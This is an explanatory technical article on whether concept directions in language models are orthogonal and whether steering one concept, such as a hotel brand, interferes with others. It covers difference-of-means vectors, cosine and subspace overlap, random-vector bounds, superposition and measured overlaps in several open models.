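# Orthogonal concept representations in language models, and whether interventions on competing concepts interfere

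## What do orthogonality and interference mean inside a language model?

To predict the next piece of a text, a language model first computes long lists of numbers called activations. Much research on the insides of models assumes that a concept, such as a mood, a topic or a hotel chain, corresponds to a direction (or a small bundle of directions) in the space of those numbers. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) calls this the linear representation hypothesis. If this is right, adding to the activations along a concept's direction while the model runs can change what it writes, which researchers call steering. Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle. A change along one then has no component along the other, which suggests that steering one concept should not affect the other.

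Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* that competing brands lie in approximately orthogonal subspaces of a model's activations, so that a platform could sell each advertiser a separate amount of promotion with little effect on its rivals. Such independence also matters to anyone who wants to control several concepts separately, because without some of it, adjusting one concept means readjusting the rest.

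### Activations, the residual stream and FFN neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Qwen3 models, for instance, split "Hyatt" into "Hy" and "att". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, that passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each text position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

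Activation space is the space of these vectors at one layer, and each text position gives one vector in it. It has 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2-XL, an older model, and 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, with so many dimensions, different parts of the model can store information in different subspaces of the residual stream without interfering with each other, and that what one layer adds stays there until another layer deletes it. Much of the intuition that concepts can be controlled separately comes from this idea.

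Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (FFN). Attention moves information between text positions. The FFN works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times the length, applies a non-linear function to them, and shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. Each number in the longer list is an FFN neuron.

Individual coordinates in the FFN's wide list are meaningful because the non-linear function acts on them, but those in the residual stream need not be. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that connect the layers to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for a concept along a direction in the stream, which may involve all the coordinates a little.

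### How to estimate a concept vector

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Collect texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, run the model on both, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Wu and colleagues then scale v to length 1, so that only its direction matters. They used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without it, while *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used only one pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". For a named thing such as a hotel chain, a natural approach is to follow *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated common nouns from the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about Hyatt".

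As an invented example, suppose activation space has three dimensions. Activations average (4, 5, 1) on prompts about Hyatt, (5, −2, 1) on prompts about Hilton, and (1, 1, 1) on unrelated prompts. Subtracting the unrelated average from the Hyatt average gives (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit vector for Hyatt is v_A = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The same subtraction for Hilton gives (4, −3, 0), so its unit vector is v_B = (0.8, −0.6, 0).

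The result depends on the baseline we subtract. If we subtracted the average of the two hotel brands instead of the average over unrelated prompts, the two vectors would be exactly opposite, because each would be half the difference between the brands, with opposite signs. Any angle between "the Hyatt direction" and "the Hilton direction" is therefore an angle between two estimates that depend on the baseline.

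### Angles between directions and between subspaces

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For the two differences above it is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) + 0 × 0 = 0. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are orthogonal, as Hyatt and Hilton are in the example. Suppose a third concept, "hotel", has the unit vector (1, 0, 0). Its cosine is 0.6 with Hyatt (an angle of about 53 degrees) and 0.8 with Hilton (about 37 degrees). Both brands have a positive cosine with "hotel" even though they are orthogonal to each other.

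When v has length 1, the dot product h·v is the signed length of the projection of an activation h onto the line through v. We call this the reading of h along v. Wu and colleagues use it to detect concepts, taking a higher reading to mean that the text contains more of the concept.

A single direction may not be enough to represent a concept. For example, the representation of Hyatt might vary along one direction when the subject is business travel and along another when it is loyalty points. All mixtures of those two directions make up a plane. A line, a plane, or their analogue in more dimensions is called a subspace. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. The floor of a room and a vertical pole are orthogonal in this sense, but the floor and a wall are not, because both contain the line where they meet. Two planes can be orthogonal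 only in a space with at least four dimensions.

Principal angles describe the cases in between. Find the smallest angle between any direction in the first subspace and any direction in the second. Set that pair of directions aside, look for the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to them, and go on until the smaller subspace has no direction left. Floor and wall have the principal angles 0 degrees (the shared line) and 90 degrees. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, compress the list into one figure, the average squared cosine:

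overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

The overlap runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. The floor and wall have an overlap of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. If the wall is tilted to make a 60-degree angle with the floor, the overlap rises to (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) interprets the overlap as the share of squared length that one subspace's axes lose, on average, when the other subspace is deleted from the activations. Deleting the floor from the wall removes the wall's horizontal axis and leaves the vertical one, so their overlap is one half. Because the overlap is an average, it can be low even when two subspaces share a direction. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are perpendicular in the other nine have an overlap of only 0.1, but a push along the shared direction would affect both concepts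 at full strength.

### Three interventions

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the concept vector to the residual stream:

h → h + a·v

The number a sets the strength of the intervention. Turner and colleagues added the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" to a model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because", and the continuation became a declaration of love. In the three-dimensional example, the activation h = (5, 5, 1) has readings of 7 along Hyatt, 1 along Hilton and 5 along "hotel". Adding 10·v_A gives (11, 13, 1), which raises the Hyatt reading to 17 and the "hotel" reading to 11 but leaves the Hilton reading at 1.

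A second intervention deletes the concept. One subtracts from h its own shadow on v:

h → h − (h·v)v

For h = (5, 5, 1) and Hyatt, this subtracts 7·v_A and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1), whose Hyatt reading is 0. Hilton is still at 1, while "hotel" has dropped from 5 to 0.8. The main difference from adding is that the amount removed depends on the activation, so little is removed when the text has nothing to do with Hyatt. The sign of v makes no difference, as *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) notes, because v and −v span the same line. A deletion at one layer may not last, because later layers can add the component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes its direction at all 80 layers of the model. Deleting a whole subspace works the same way, except that it subtracts the shadow on the subspace instead of the shadow on the line.

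The third intervention acts inside the FFN and multiplies chosen neurons by a factor λ:

h_i → λ·h_i for each chosen neuron i, with the others unchanged

Yun and colleagues use this intervention for brands. Each neuron adds its activation h_i times a fixed vector w_i, the neuron's output weights, to the residual stream. Scaling neuron i by λ therefore adds a further (λ − 1)·h_i·w_i. This resembles steering by addition, except that the amount added depends on how active the neuron already is, and an inactive neuron stays inactive under any λ. If two brands have no chosen neuron in common, their neuron sets are exactly orthogonal in the FFN's space because they are different coordinates. The vectors w_i that carry their effects into the stream can still be at any angle to each other.

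When Yun and colleagues amplify neurons for several brands at once, they also shrink the whole FFN vector back to its original length, because otherwise the model tends to repeat itself. This weakens the neurons they did not amplify. For example, three neurons with activations (1, 2, 2) form a vector of length 3. Doubling the first gives (2, 2, 2), and restoring the original length gives about (1.73, 1.73, 1.73), which leaves the other two neurons about 13 per cent below their original activations.

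### What "interference" can mean

Papers on steering use words such as interference, leakage, entanglement and spillover for at least three different things.

We can compute geometric overlap from the vectors v_A and v_B, or from two subspaces, without generating any text.

A cross-effect is the change in a model's behaviour with respect to concept B when we intervene only on concept A. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that, once steered towards "beautiful", is likely to call a piano softer. The measure has to concern the concept itself, since almost any intervention changes the wording. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction altered 42 of 50 answers in one run while the behaviour under study survived. Sharma and colleagues measure the difference between the log-probabilities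 of two fixed responses, such as refusing and complying. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, ask a judge whether a steered or an unsteered answer puts more emphasis on a value that the steering was not meant to promote. The cross-effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A, even though the angle between their directions is the same both ways.

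The interaction between two interventions is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model names Hyatt in 10 of 100 answers about hotels. Promoting Hyatt alone raises the count to 40, and promoting Hilton alone lowers it to 8. If the two effects simply added, promoting both would give 38. If the count is actually 25, the interaction is the shortfall of 13. Its size depends on the scale of measurement. If a brand has a probability of 50 per cent, raising its log-odds by 2 brings it to 88 per cent, and raising them by 2 again brings it to 98 per cent. Two interventions that add exactly in log-odds can therefore appear to weaken each other when measured in percentages.

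One line of algebra connects the first sense to the second. With vectors of length 1, the reading along v_B after a push of size a along v_A is

(h + a·v_A)·v_B = h·v_B + a·cos(v_A, v_B)

A push of size a along v_A changes the reading of concept B by a times the cosine of the angle between v_A and v_B. In Pan and colleagues' example, the cosine is 0.7, so 70 per cent of the push carries over to B. At a cosine of 0.1, 10 per cent carries over, and at a right angle none does. If the model's behaviour concerning B depended only on this reading, orthogonal concepts would have no cross-effects. The effects of several pushes add, so pushes along v_A and v_C together change B's reading by a·cos(v_A, v_B) + b·cos(v_C, v_B). In a purely linear system, adding vectors can therefore produce cross-effects when the concepts are not orthogonal, but never an interaction. Deleting directions can produce one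 unless the directions are perpendicular, because the second deletion starts from a vector that the first has already changed.

A real model has dozens of non-linear layers between the push and the output, but an approximate rule still holds for small pushes, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses it to motivate its forecasts. Let g be the direction in which a later quantity, such as the score of the word "Hilton", is most sensitive to changes in h. A push a·v_A then changes that score by roughly a·(v_A·g). The effect depends on the angle between v_A and g, and g may differ from the Hilton vector computed as a difference of means. Suppose that later layers raise Hilton's score along v_B, and also by half a point for every point on the "hotel" reading, as could happen if a passage about hotels makes every hotel's name more likely. Then g =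 v_B + 0.5·(1, 0, 0), its dot product with v_A is 0.3, and a push of 10 towards Hyatt raises Hilton's score by 3, although the two brand vectors are exactly orthogonal.

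## When does high dimension make concepts nearly orthogonal?

Yun and colleagues expect little interference between brands partly because activation space has so many dimensions. They describe the near-orthogonality of brands as both a theoretical and an empirical result, but the main text of their paper contains no derivation. A short derivation exists for unrelated directions, but it is less clear whether it applies to hotel chains.

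### The angle between two random directions

Suppose two unit vectors are drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, suggests treating the first as the north pole, so that the cosine between the two is the first coordinate of the second vector. Its mean is 0 because every vector is as likely as its opposite. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

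When d is large, the angle between two random vectors in d dimensions is approximately normally distributed around 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1/√d radians. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces this result back to Borel. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64 of a radian, or about 0.9 degrees, so about two thirds of random pairs lie within 0.9 degrees of perpendicular and 95 per cent within 1.8 degrees.

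Large cosines are much rarer than the standard deviation alone would suggest. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work with random vectors whose coordinates are all either 1/√d or −1/√d. The cosine between two of them is the average of d coin flips worth +1 or −1, and a standard inequality for such averages gives

P(|cos| > e) ≤ 2·exp(−d·e²/2)

For d = 4,096, the chance that a given pair has a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than 3 in a billion.

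### How many directions fit

There can be only d exactly perpendicular directions in d dimensions. If we tolerate cosines up to e, there is room for many more. Among n random vectors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair exceeds e is at most the sum of the chances for the individual pairs (the union bound). That sum is less than n²·exp(−d·e²/2), which stays below 1 as long as

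n < exp(d·e²/4)

Below that number, some arrangement with all cosines within e must exist, because a random draw has a positive chance of producing one. The formula gives these counts for GPT-2-XL's width, for 4,096 dimensions and for the width of Gemma 3 27B:

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Vectors within 0.1 of orthogonal | Vectors within 0.2 of orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
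| 1,600 | 0.025 | 55 | 9 million |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5,376 | 0.014 | 690,000 | 2 × 10²³ |

A space of 1,600 dimensions holds 1,600 exactly perpendicular vectors, so the 55 in the first row means only that random placement has no advantage at that tolerance. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives more than 4,096 vectors only once we allow cosines of about 0.09. The very large numbers of vectors people quote for high-dimensional spaces depend on allowing cosines of 0.1 or 0.2, several times larger than that of a typical random pair.

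*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives separate limiting distributions for the angle between a typical pair of random directions and the angle between the closest pair. Rearranging the formula above gives a rough ceiling of √(4·ln n / d) on the closest pair's cosine. For example, a thousand brands with random directions in 4,096 dimensions make about half a million pairs. Most of these pairs have cosines of around 0.01 or 0.02, but the closest pair's cosine may reach about 0.08.

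The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 gives a similar count. It guarantees that we can map any n points into a space whose dimension is a constant times (ln n)/e², while changing every distance between them by at most a fraction e. If we apply it to the origin and the tips of n perpendicular unit vectors, the vectors' lengths and the distances between their tips hardly change, so the angles hardly change either. The result is n nearly orthogonal vectors in far fewer than n dimensions. The number of nearly orthogonal vectors can therefore grow exponentially with dimension, but not much faster. A 2003 theorem of Alon, which Garg and colleagues use, shows that n vectors within e of orthogonal need a number of dimensions at least proportional to (ln n)/(e²·ln(1/e)).

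The Welch bound sets a limit from the other side. However cleverly we arrange n > d unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair must satisfy

|cos| ≥ √((n − d) / (d·(n − 1)))

To see why, write all the dot products into an n × n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are non-zero, because the vectors lie in d dimensions, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. The squares of all the entries in the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/d − n for the other n(n − 1) entries. Their average square is therefore at least (n − d)/(d·(n − 1)), and the largest square is at least as large as the average.

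Three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet the bound exactly, with cosines of −0.5. They form an equiangular tight frame, and *Generic MANOVA limit theorems for products of projections* (Kunisky, 2023) notes that such frames always meet the bound. Every pair of vectors in the frame has the same absolute cosine, and the vectors cover the space evenly, meaning that their squared dot products with any unit vector add up to the same total. Such a frame can have at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors in d dimensions, or 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. When the number of vectors n is much larger than d, the bound approaches 1/√d, which is also the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors. So when a model has many more concepts than dimensions, even an optimal arrangement has almost as much overlap on average as a random one, though it can avoid the pairs that overlap most.

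### Superposition

A network uses superposition when it stores more concepts than it has dimensions, on directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, pointed to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma as a reason to think this possible and then showed small networks doing it. Because the directions overlap, an active concept slightly shifts the readings of others. Elhage and colleagues argued that a network can tolerate this interference when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few texts mention Hyatt, for example, so on most texts its direction doesn't shift the readings of other concepts.

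In their smallest demonstration, a network is trained to compress five quantities, or features, into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

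The pentagon works only for sparse features. The cosine is 0.31 between neighbouring corners and −0.81 between corners further apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the other two have readings of −0.81. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62, higher than that of either active feature.

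*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network with equally important features. If the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, their vectors can be orthogonal. If it represents more, the vectors have to overlap. Over a range of cases, the network overlaps some features and leaves others out.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how overlaps change with width. They trained toy networks on as many as 10,240 features of varying frequency and adjusted a training setting that controls how many features a network represents. In the networks that represented all of them, the reconstruction error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width, unless the feature frequencies were very unequal. The mean squared overlap also falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. About d²/2 of the features, mostly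 the frequent ones, came close to the average overlap that the Welch bound allows. The rarer features overlapped more.

They then looked at four families of real language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's final matrix contains one vector for every token in its vocabulary. The mean squared cosine between these vectors also fell roughly as one over the width.

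This is good evidence that wider models keep their tokens further apart, at least at the output. But the figure is an average over all pairs of tokens, and most pairs in a vocabulary of fifty thousand are unrelated, like "Tuesday" and "copper". The average could fall steadily with width while "Hyatt" and "Hilton" stayed close together. Rare features ended up with the larger overlaps in the toy networks, which raises a concern about small brands. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve the toy model rigorously, and they do not explain why real models have such strong superposition.

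### Competing brands are not random directions

The counts above assume the directions are unrelated, but competitors are related almost by definition. They sell similar things to the same people, and texts about them use many of the same words.

Suppose every hotel brand's vector has a cosine of 0.6 with a common "hotel" direction, and the rest of each vector is random. Two such brands have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, plus noise from the random parts with a standard deviation of about 0.64/√d. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions halves the noise, from 0.010 to 0.005, but does not change the 0.36 that comes from the shared direction.

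In the earlier three-dimensional example, Hyatt and Hilton were orthogonal even though both had a large "hotel" component, because their other components pointed in opposite directions and cancelled the shared part exactly. If those other components were random in a high-dimensional space, they would cancel almost none of it, and the cosine would be about 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

A researcher can remove the shared part by subtracting the average hotel-brand vector from each brand's vector. The resulting vectors add up to zero. If n such vectors have equal length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1). This is about −0.11 for ten brands and −1 for two, which is why the two hotel vectors in the earlier example became exact opposites under this baseline. With many brands, the angles are close to 90 degrees on average, whatever they were before the subtraction.

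In *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, Zhou (2026) assumes that feature directions are random to derive limits on combining them, and calls this a baseline from which real features depart. In CLEVR, a collection of images of simple coloured objects, the directions for colours and shapes are correlated, and combinations of them broke down sooner than combinations of random directions did.

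A model can tell Hyatt from Hilton without storing them at right angles, because the direction it uses to represent a concept can differ from the direction it uses to read that concept. Garg and colleagues call these the representation vector and the probe vector. The model can read one concept without interference from another only if the first concept's probe is perpendicular to the second's representation. The two representations can be at almost any angle to each other.

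A numerical version of the construction in their proof starts with a set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors: one vector c for each brand, and two extra vectors, p and q. Each brand's representation is c + 2p, and its probe is c + 2q. Any two representations have a cosine of about 0.8 because they share the long component 2p. Yet a brand's probe has a dot product of about 1 with its own representation and about 0 with every other, so a push along Hyatt's representation hardly changes Hilton's reading. The construction depends on long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that different concepts have nearly orthogonal representations when all representations and probes have lengths close to 1 and the reading errors are small.

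A high cosine between two brand vectors does not prove that the brands interfere. Adding a difference of means to steer a model moves its activations along something like a representation vector, and the effect on a rival brand depends on which directions in those activations later layers use.

### Effective dimension

The d in these formulas is the number of dimensions that the vectors use. If activations varied equally along 100 axes and not at all along the other 3,996, every difference between two average activations would lie in a 100-dimensional space. The typical cosine between unrelated concepts would then be 0.1 instead of 0.016. The upper bound on the largest cosine between any two of 28,000 random vectors would rise from 0.1 to 0.64, and the space would have room for far fewer nearly orthogonal concepts.

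Real activations vary by different amounts along different axes, and a common way to reduce this to one number is

effective dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The effective dimension equals d when all d variances are equal. When they differ, the typical cosine of two random vectors with those variances is roughly one over the square root of the effective dimension. Suppose ten axes carry half of the total variance and the other 4,086 share the rest equally. The effective dimension is about 40 and the typical cosine is roughly 0.15, even though the vectors vary along all 4,096 axes.

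Even when the effective dimension is small, it may still be possible to control concepts independently. If the few dominant axes reflect something irrelevant to brands, such as position in the text, comparing matched prompts removes most of their contribution. Independent control depends on how many dimensions are left for the differences between concepts.

### Small overlaps add up

A cosine of 0.016 is negligible for one pair of concepts, but an activation contains many concepts at once. Suppose m concepts are active with strength 1 in random directions. The reading of an absent concept is then the sum of m small cosines. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of

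√(m/d)

In 4,096 dimensions, 40 active concepts produce noise of about 0.1, and 400 produce about 0.31. When there are as many active concepts as dimensions, the noise is as strong as the signal from a concept that is present.

This assumes the signs are random. If the m cosines all have size e and the same sign, the reading shifts by m·e, so ten overlaps of 0.1 produce the same reading as an active concept. Garg and colleagues use this worst case to calculate how many dimensions a model needs for simple dot products to accurately recover every combination of m active concepts. The number grows roughly as m². To keep the error below 0.5 with ten active concepts, their construction requires cosines below 0.05, and at that tolerance random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have no advantage over the perpendicular axes. With non-linear recovery, the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion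 to m, apart from a logarithmic factor.

A network's non-linear step can filter out much of this noise. If a neuron responds only to readings above 0.3 and 40 concepts are active, about 34 of 28,000 absent concepts will exceed the threshold by accident. With 160 active concepts, the noise doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and about 1,800 will exceed it. Having few concepts active at once matters so much to superposition because four times as many active concepts produce about fifty times as many false positives.

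Zhou notes that setting negative values to zero also has a drawback. It lets positive noise through and blocks negative noise, so the errors no longer average out. Without a threshold, a neuron's mean output is 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. Over many neurons, these small positive errors can add up to a systematic shift.

Pushing two concepts whose directions are similar also disturbs third concepts more. A push's squared component along a random direction is, on average, the push's squared length divided by d. Two perpendicular pushes of length 1 have a combined squared length of 2. If their cosine is 0.36 instead, the combined squared length is 2.72, so the disturbance to an unrelated concept has 36 per cent more variance. Zhou's formula gives the alignment a weight of order 1/√d, which would make this effect far larger in a wide model. For random third directions the weight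 should be 1/d, because the whole squared length is divided by d. Real models depart from all these calculations when researchers steer several concepts together, since the active concepts are neither random nor equally strong.

### Subspaces are harder to separate than lines

Yun and colleagues claim that brands occupy approximately orthogonal subspaces. This is a stronger claim than saying that brands have approximately orthogonal single directions, because it requires every combination of one subspace's axes to be nearly orthogonal to every combination of another's.

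Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. This is the average squared length of a unit vector from one subspace after it is projected onto the other. The projection keeps k of the vector's d perpendicular components, and each component has an average square of 1/d. For k = 100 and d = 2,560, the expected overlap is 0.04, which seems small.

The closest directions are a different matter. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derives how the principal angles are distributed when k and d are both large. For two subspaces of equal dimension, with a = k/d, the squared cosines fill a range from 0 to 4a(1 − a). The closest pair of directions therefore has a cosine near

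2√(a(1 − a))

For k = 100 and d = 2,560, the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, has a cosine of 0.39, an angle of about 67 degrees. Two random lines in the same space typically have a cosine of only 0.02. The subspaces come much closer because each contains every mixture of its 100 axes, and with so many directions to choose from, some pairs match quite well by chance.

Even for ten-dimensional subspaces of this space, the closest directions have a cosine of about 0.12. But when each subspace takes up half of the dimensions, Aubrun notes that the principal angles are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. The closest directions then practically coincide. Any larger subspaces must share a direction, because their dimensions add up to more than the space has.

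Aubrun's theorem describes the bulk of the angles, so a single pair of directions could still be closer than the edge of the range. Earlier work addresses the closest pair, whose squared cosine is the largest eigenvalue of the product of two random projections. Collins studied this eigenvalue in *Product of random projections, Jacobi ensembles and universality problems*, and *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives its limiting distribution for real-valued subspaces. Kunisky proves that the same edge holds for some less random subspaces when one of the two has half the dimension of the whole space, and conjectures that it holds for other sizes too.

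The average figure of 0.04 is a squared length, so its square root, 0.2, is the relevant number for steering. A push of size 10 in a random direction inside Hyatt's 100-dimensional subspace has a projection of length 2 onto Hilton's. That projection is spread over 100 axes, with a component of only about 0.2 along each. If the push follows the closest direction, the projection has length 3.9 and lies along a single axis.

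Yun and colleagues amplify up to 800 neurons for each brand. If the output weights of each brand's 800 neurons were random directions in a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, the subspaces of two brands would have an overlap of 0.31, and their closest directions would have a cosine of 0.93. With this many neurons, the subspaces would be far from orthogonal even if the brands had nothing in common.

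At any one text position, however, doubling the activations of those 800 neurons adds only one vector to the stream, the sum of their output weights multiplied by their current activations. Two unrelated sums are again like two random lines, with a typical cosine of 0.02. How much of the overlap between the subspaces matters in practice therefore depends on which neurons are active together, which the number of dimensions doesn't determine.

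## How close to orthogonal are the concept vectors measured in language models?

Researchers have measured the cosines between hundreds of concept vectors for ordinary words, character traits and scales such as soft–hard. These cosines are typically more than ten times as large as those between random vectors, and they are largest between related concepts.

### The average cosine can hide large overlaps

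*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the cosines between 500 concept vectors from Gemma 3 27B, for words such as "bread", "justice" and "orchids". They average 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281, about twenty times the 0.0136 expected for random vectors in the model's 5,376 dimensions. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about 72 per cent of the 124,750 pairs have a cosine more than 0.1 from zero, and 29 per cent have one more than 0.3 from zero. With random vectors, fewer than one pair in a billion would have a cosine more than 0.1 from zero.

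The average near zero is weak evidence of orthogonality, because positive and negative cosines cancel. For n vectors of length 1, multiplying out the squared length of their sum gives

|v_1 + … + v_n|² = n + n(n − 1) × (average cosine)

The average cosine therefore depends only on the length of the vectors' sum. Suppose 100 vectors equal v and another 100 equal −v. Their sum is zero and their average cosine is −0.005, although every pair lies along the same line. In Gemma, subtracting the average for 100 unrelated nouns removes most of what nouns have in common, so the remaining vectors should sum to roughly zero, whatever the angles between individual pairs.

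Squaring the cosines stops positive and negative values from cancelling in the average. The average squared cosine between pairs of the 500 concept vectors is 0.080. For random vectors in d dimensions it is 1/d, so the concept vectors overlap as much as random vectors in 12 or 13 dimensions. They need not lie in such a small space, because a few strong shared directions are enough to produce large overlaps. In Gemma, the strongest direction accounts for 18.4 per cent of the variance between the concept vectors. Prompts about code, science and concrete objects fall towards one end of it, and prompts about abstract concepts or the model's own identity fall towards the other. Two hotel chains probably have similar positions along this direction, which would tend to make the cosine between their vectors positive, apart from any effect of what hotels have in common.

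### Related concepts have small angles between them

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured concepts that are more closely related. They took 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, and had language models write 1,000 stories for each side. Matched stories share their setting and characters. The difference of means between the two sides gives one vector per pair of opposites.

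In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference (an angle of 19 degrees), 0.887 with emotional availability versus withdrawal, and 0.850 with care versus harm. Its median cosine with the other 1,035 vectors is 0.163, or about 81 degrees. That median is ten times the typical cosine between random vectors in the model's 4,096 dimensions, even though the angle is close to 90 degrees. When the other concepts are ranked by their cosine with warmth, the values fall gradually, with no gap between a group of related concepts and the rest.

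For the whole set, Scherbakov and colleagues calculated an effective dimension of 10.3, using the formula in the previous section. For vectors of length 1, the effective dimension is one over the average squared cosine, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. A value of 10.3 implies a typical (root-mean-square) cosine of about 0.31 between different concepts, again about twenty times the random value. Four directions carry half of the total squared length, and 46 carry 90 per cent.

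With cosines this high, warmth and empathy are very far from orthogonal, but they are still distinct directions rather than one direction measured twice with a little error. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this by splitting each concept's stories into two halves and computing a vector from each. The two vectors for the same concept had a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, depending on the model. They then compared the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour with the distance that estimation error would produce, measuring both as the sine of an angle. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the distance expected from error.

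They also used an algorithm to group the vectors into families with high cosines. The table gives the average cosine within five of the families. Random sets of the same size average about 0.07.

| Family | Concepts | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Warmth and care | 67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
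| Control and dominance | 74 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The values in the Qwen column are high partly because the algorithm used Qwen's cosines to form the families. The other two models are a fairer test, and their values are nearly as high. This agreement suggests that the angles are not accidents of how each model arranged its concepts. However, all three models were given the same stories, so some of the agreement could come from the stories' wording.

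The overall figures also depend on which concepts are measured. Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts for their relevance to AI safety, and some are near-synonyms, such as "correct code" and "code without errors". A list with fewer near-synonyms would probably have a lower typical cosine.

### The angles resemble human associations

The scales that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied are less open to this objection. Psychologists chose 20 of them to cover the range of meaning as fully as possible. A later survey added 16 more, and Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four that overlapped too much with others. In the later survey, 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, and each word received about 24 ratings on each scale.

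For each of the 32 remaining scales, Kozlowski and Boutyline computed a semantic axis in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They took ten pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and great–terrible, subtracted the vector for the second word from the vector for the first, and averaged the ten differences. They then compared each word's position along each axis with the human ratings. The correlation was positive for every scale, ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. When people's ratings on two scales correlated strongly, the two axes also tended to have a high cosine.

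Principal component analysis finds the directions that account for the most variation in a set of vectors. If the 32 axes were exactly orthogonal and equally long, each direction would account for 1/32 of the variation, and any three for 9.4 per cent. Chance overlaps between random axes would raise the share of the top three to about 11 per cent. In the 3B model the top three accounted for more than 45 per cent, and in the 70B model for more than 33 per cent. For axes of equal length, shares this large require a typical cosine of at least 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. Random axes in the models' 3,072 and 8,192 dimensions would have typical cosines of 0.018 and 0.011.

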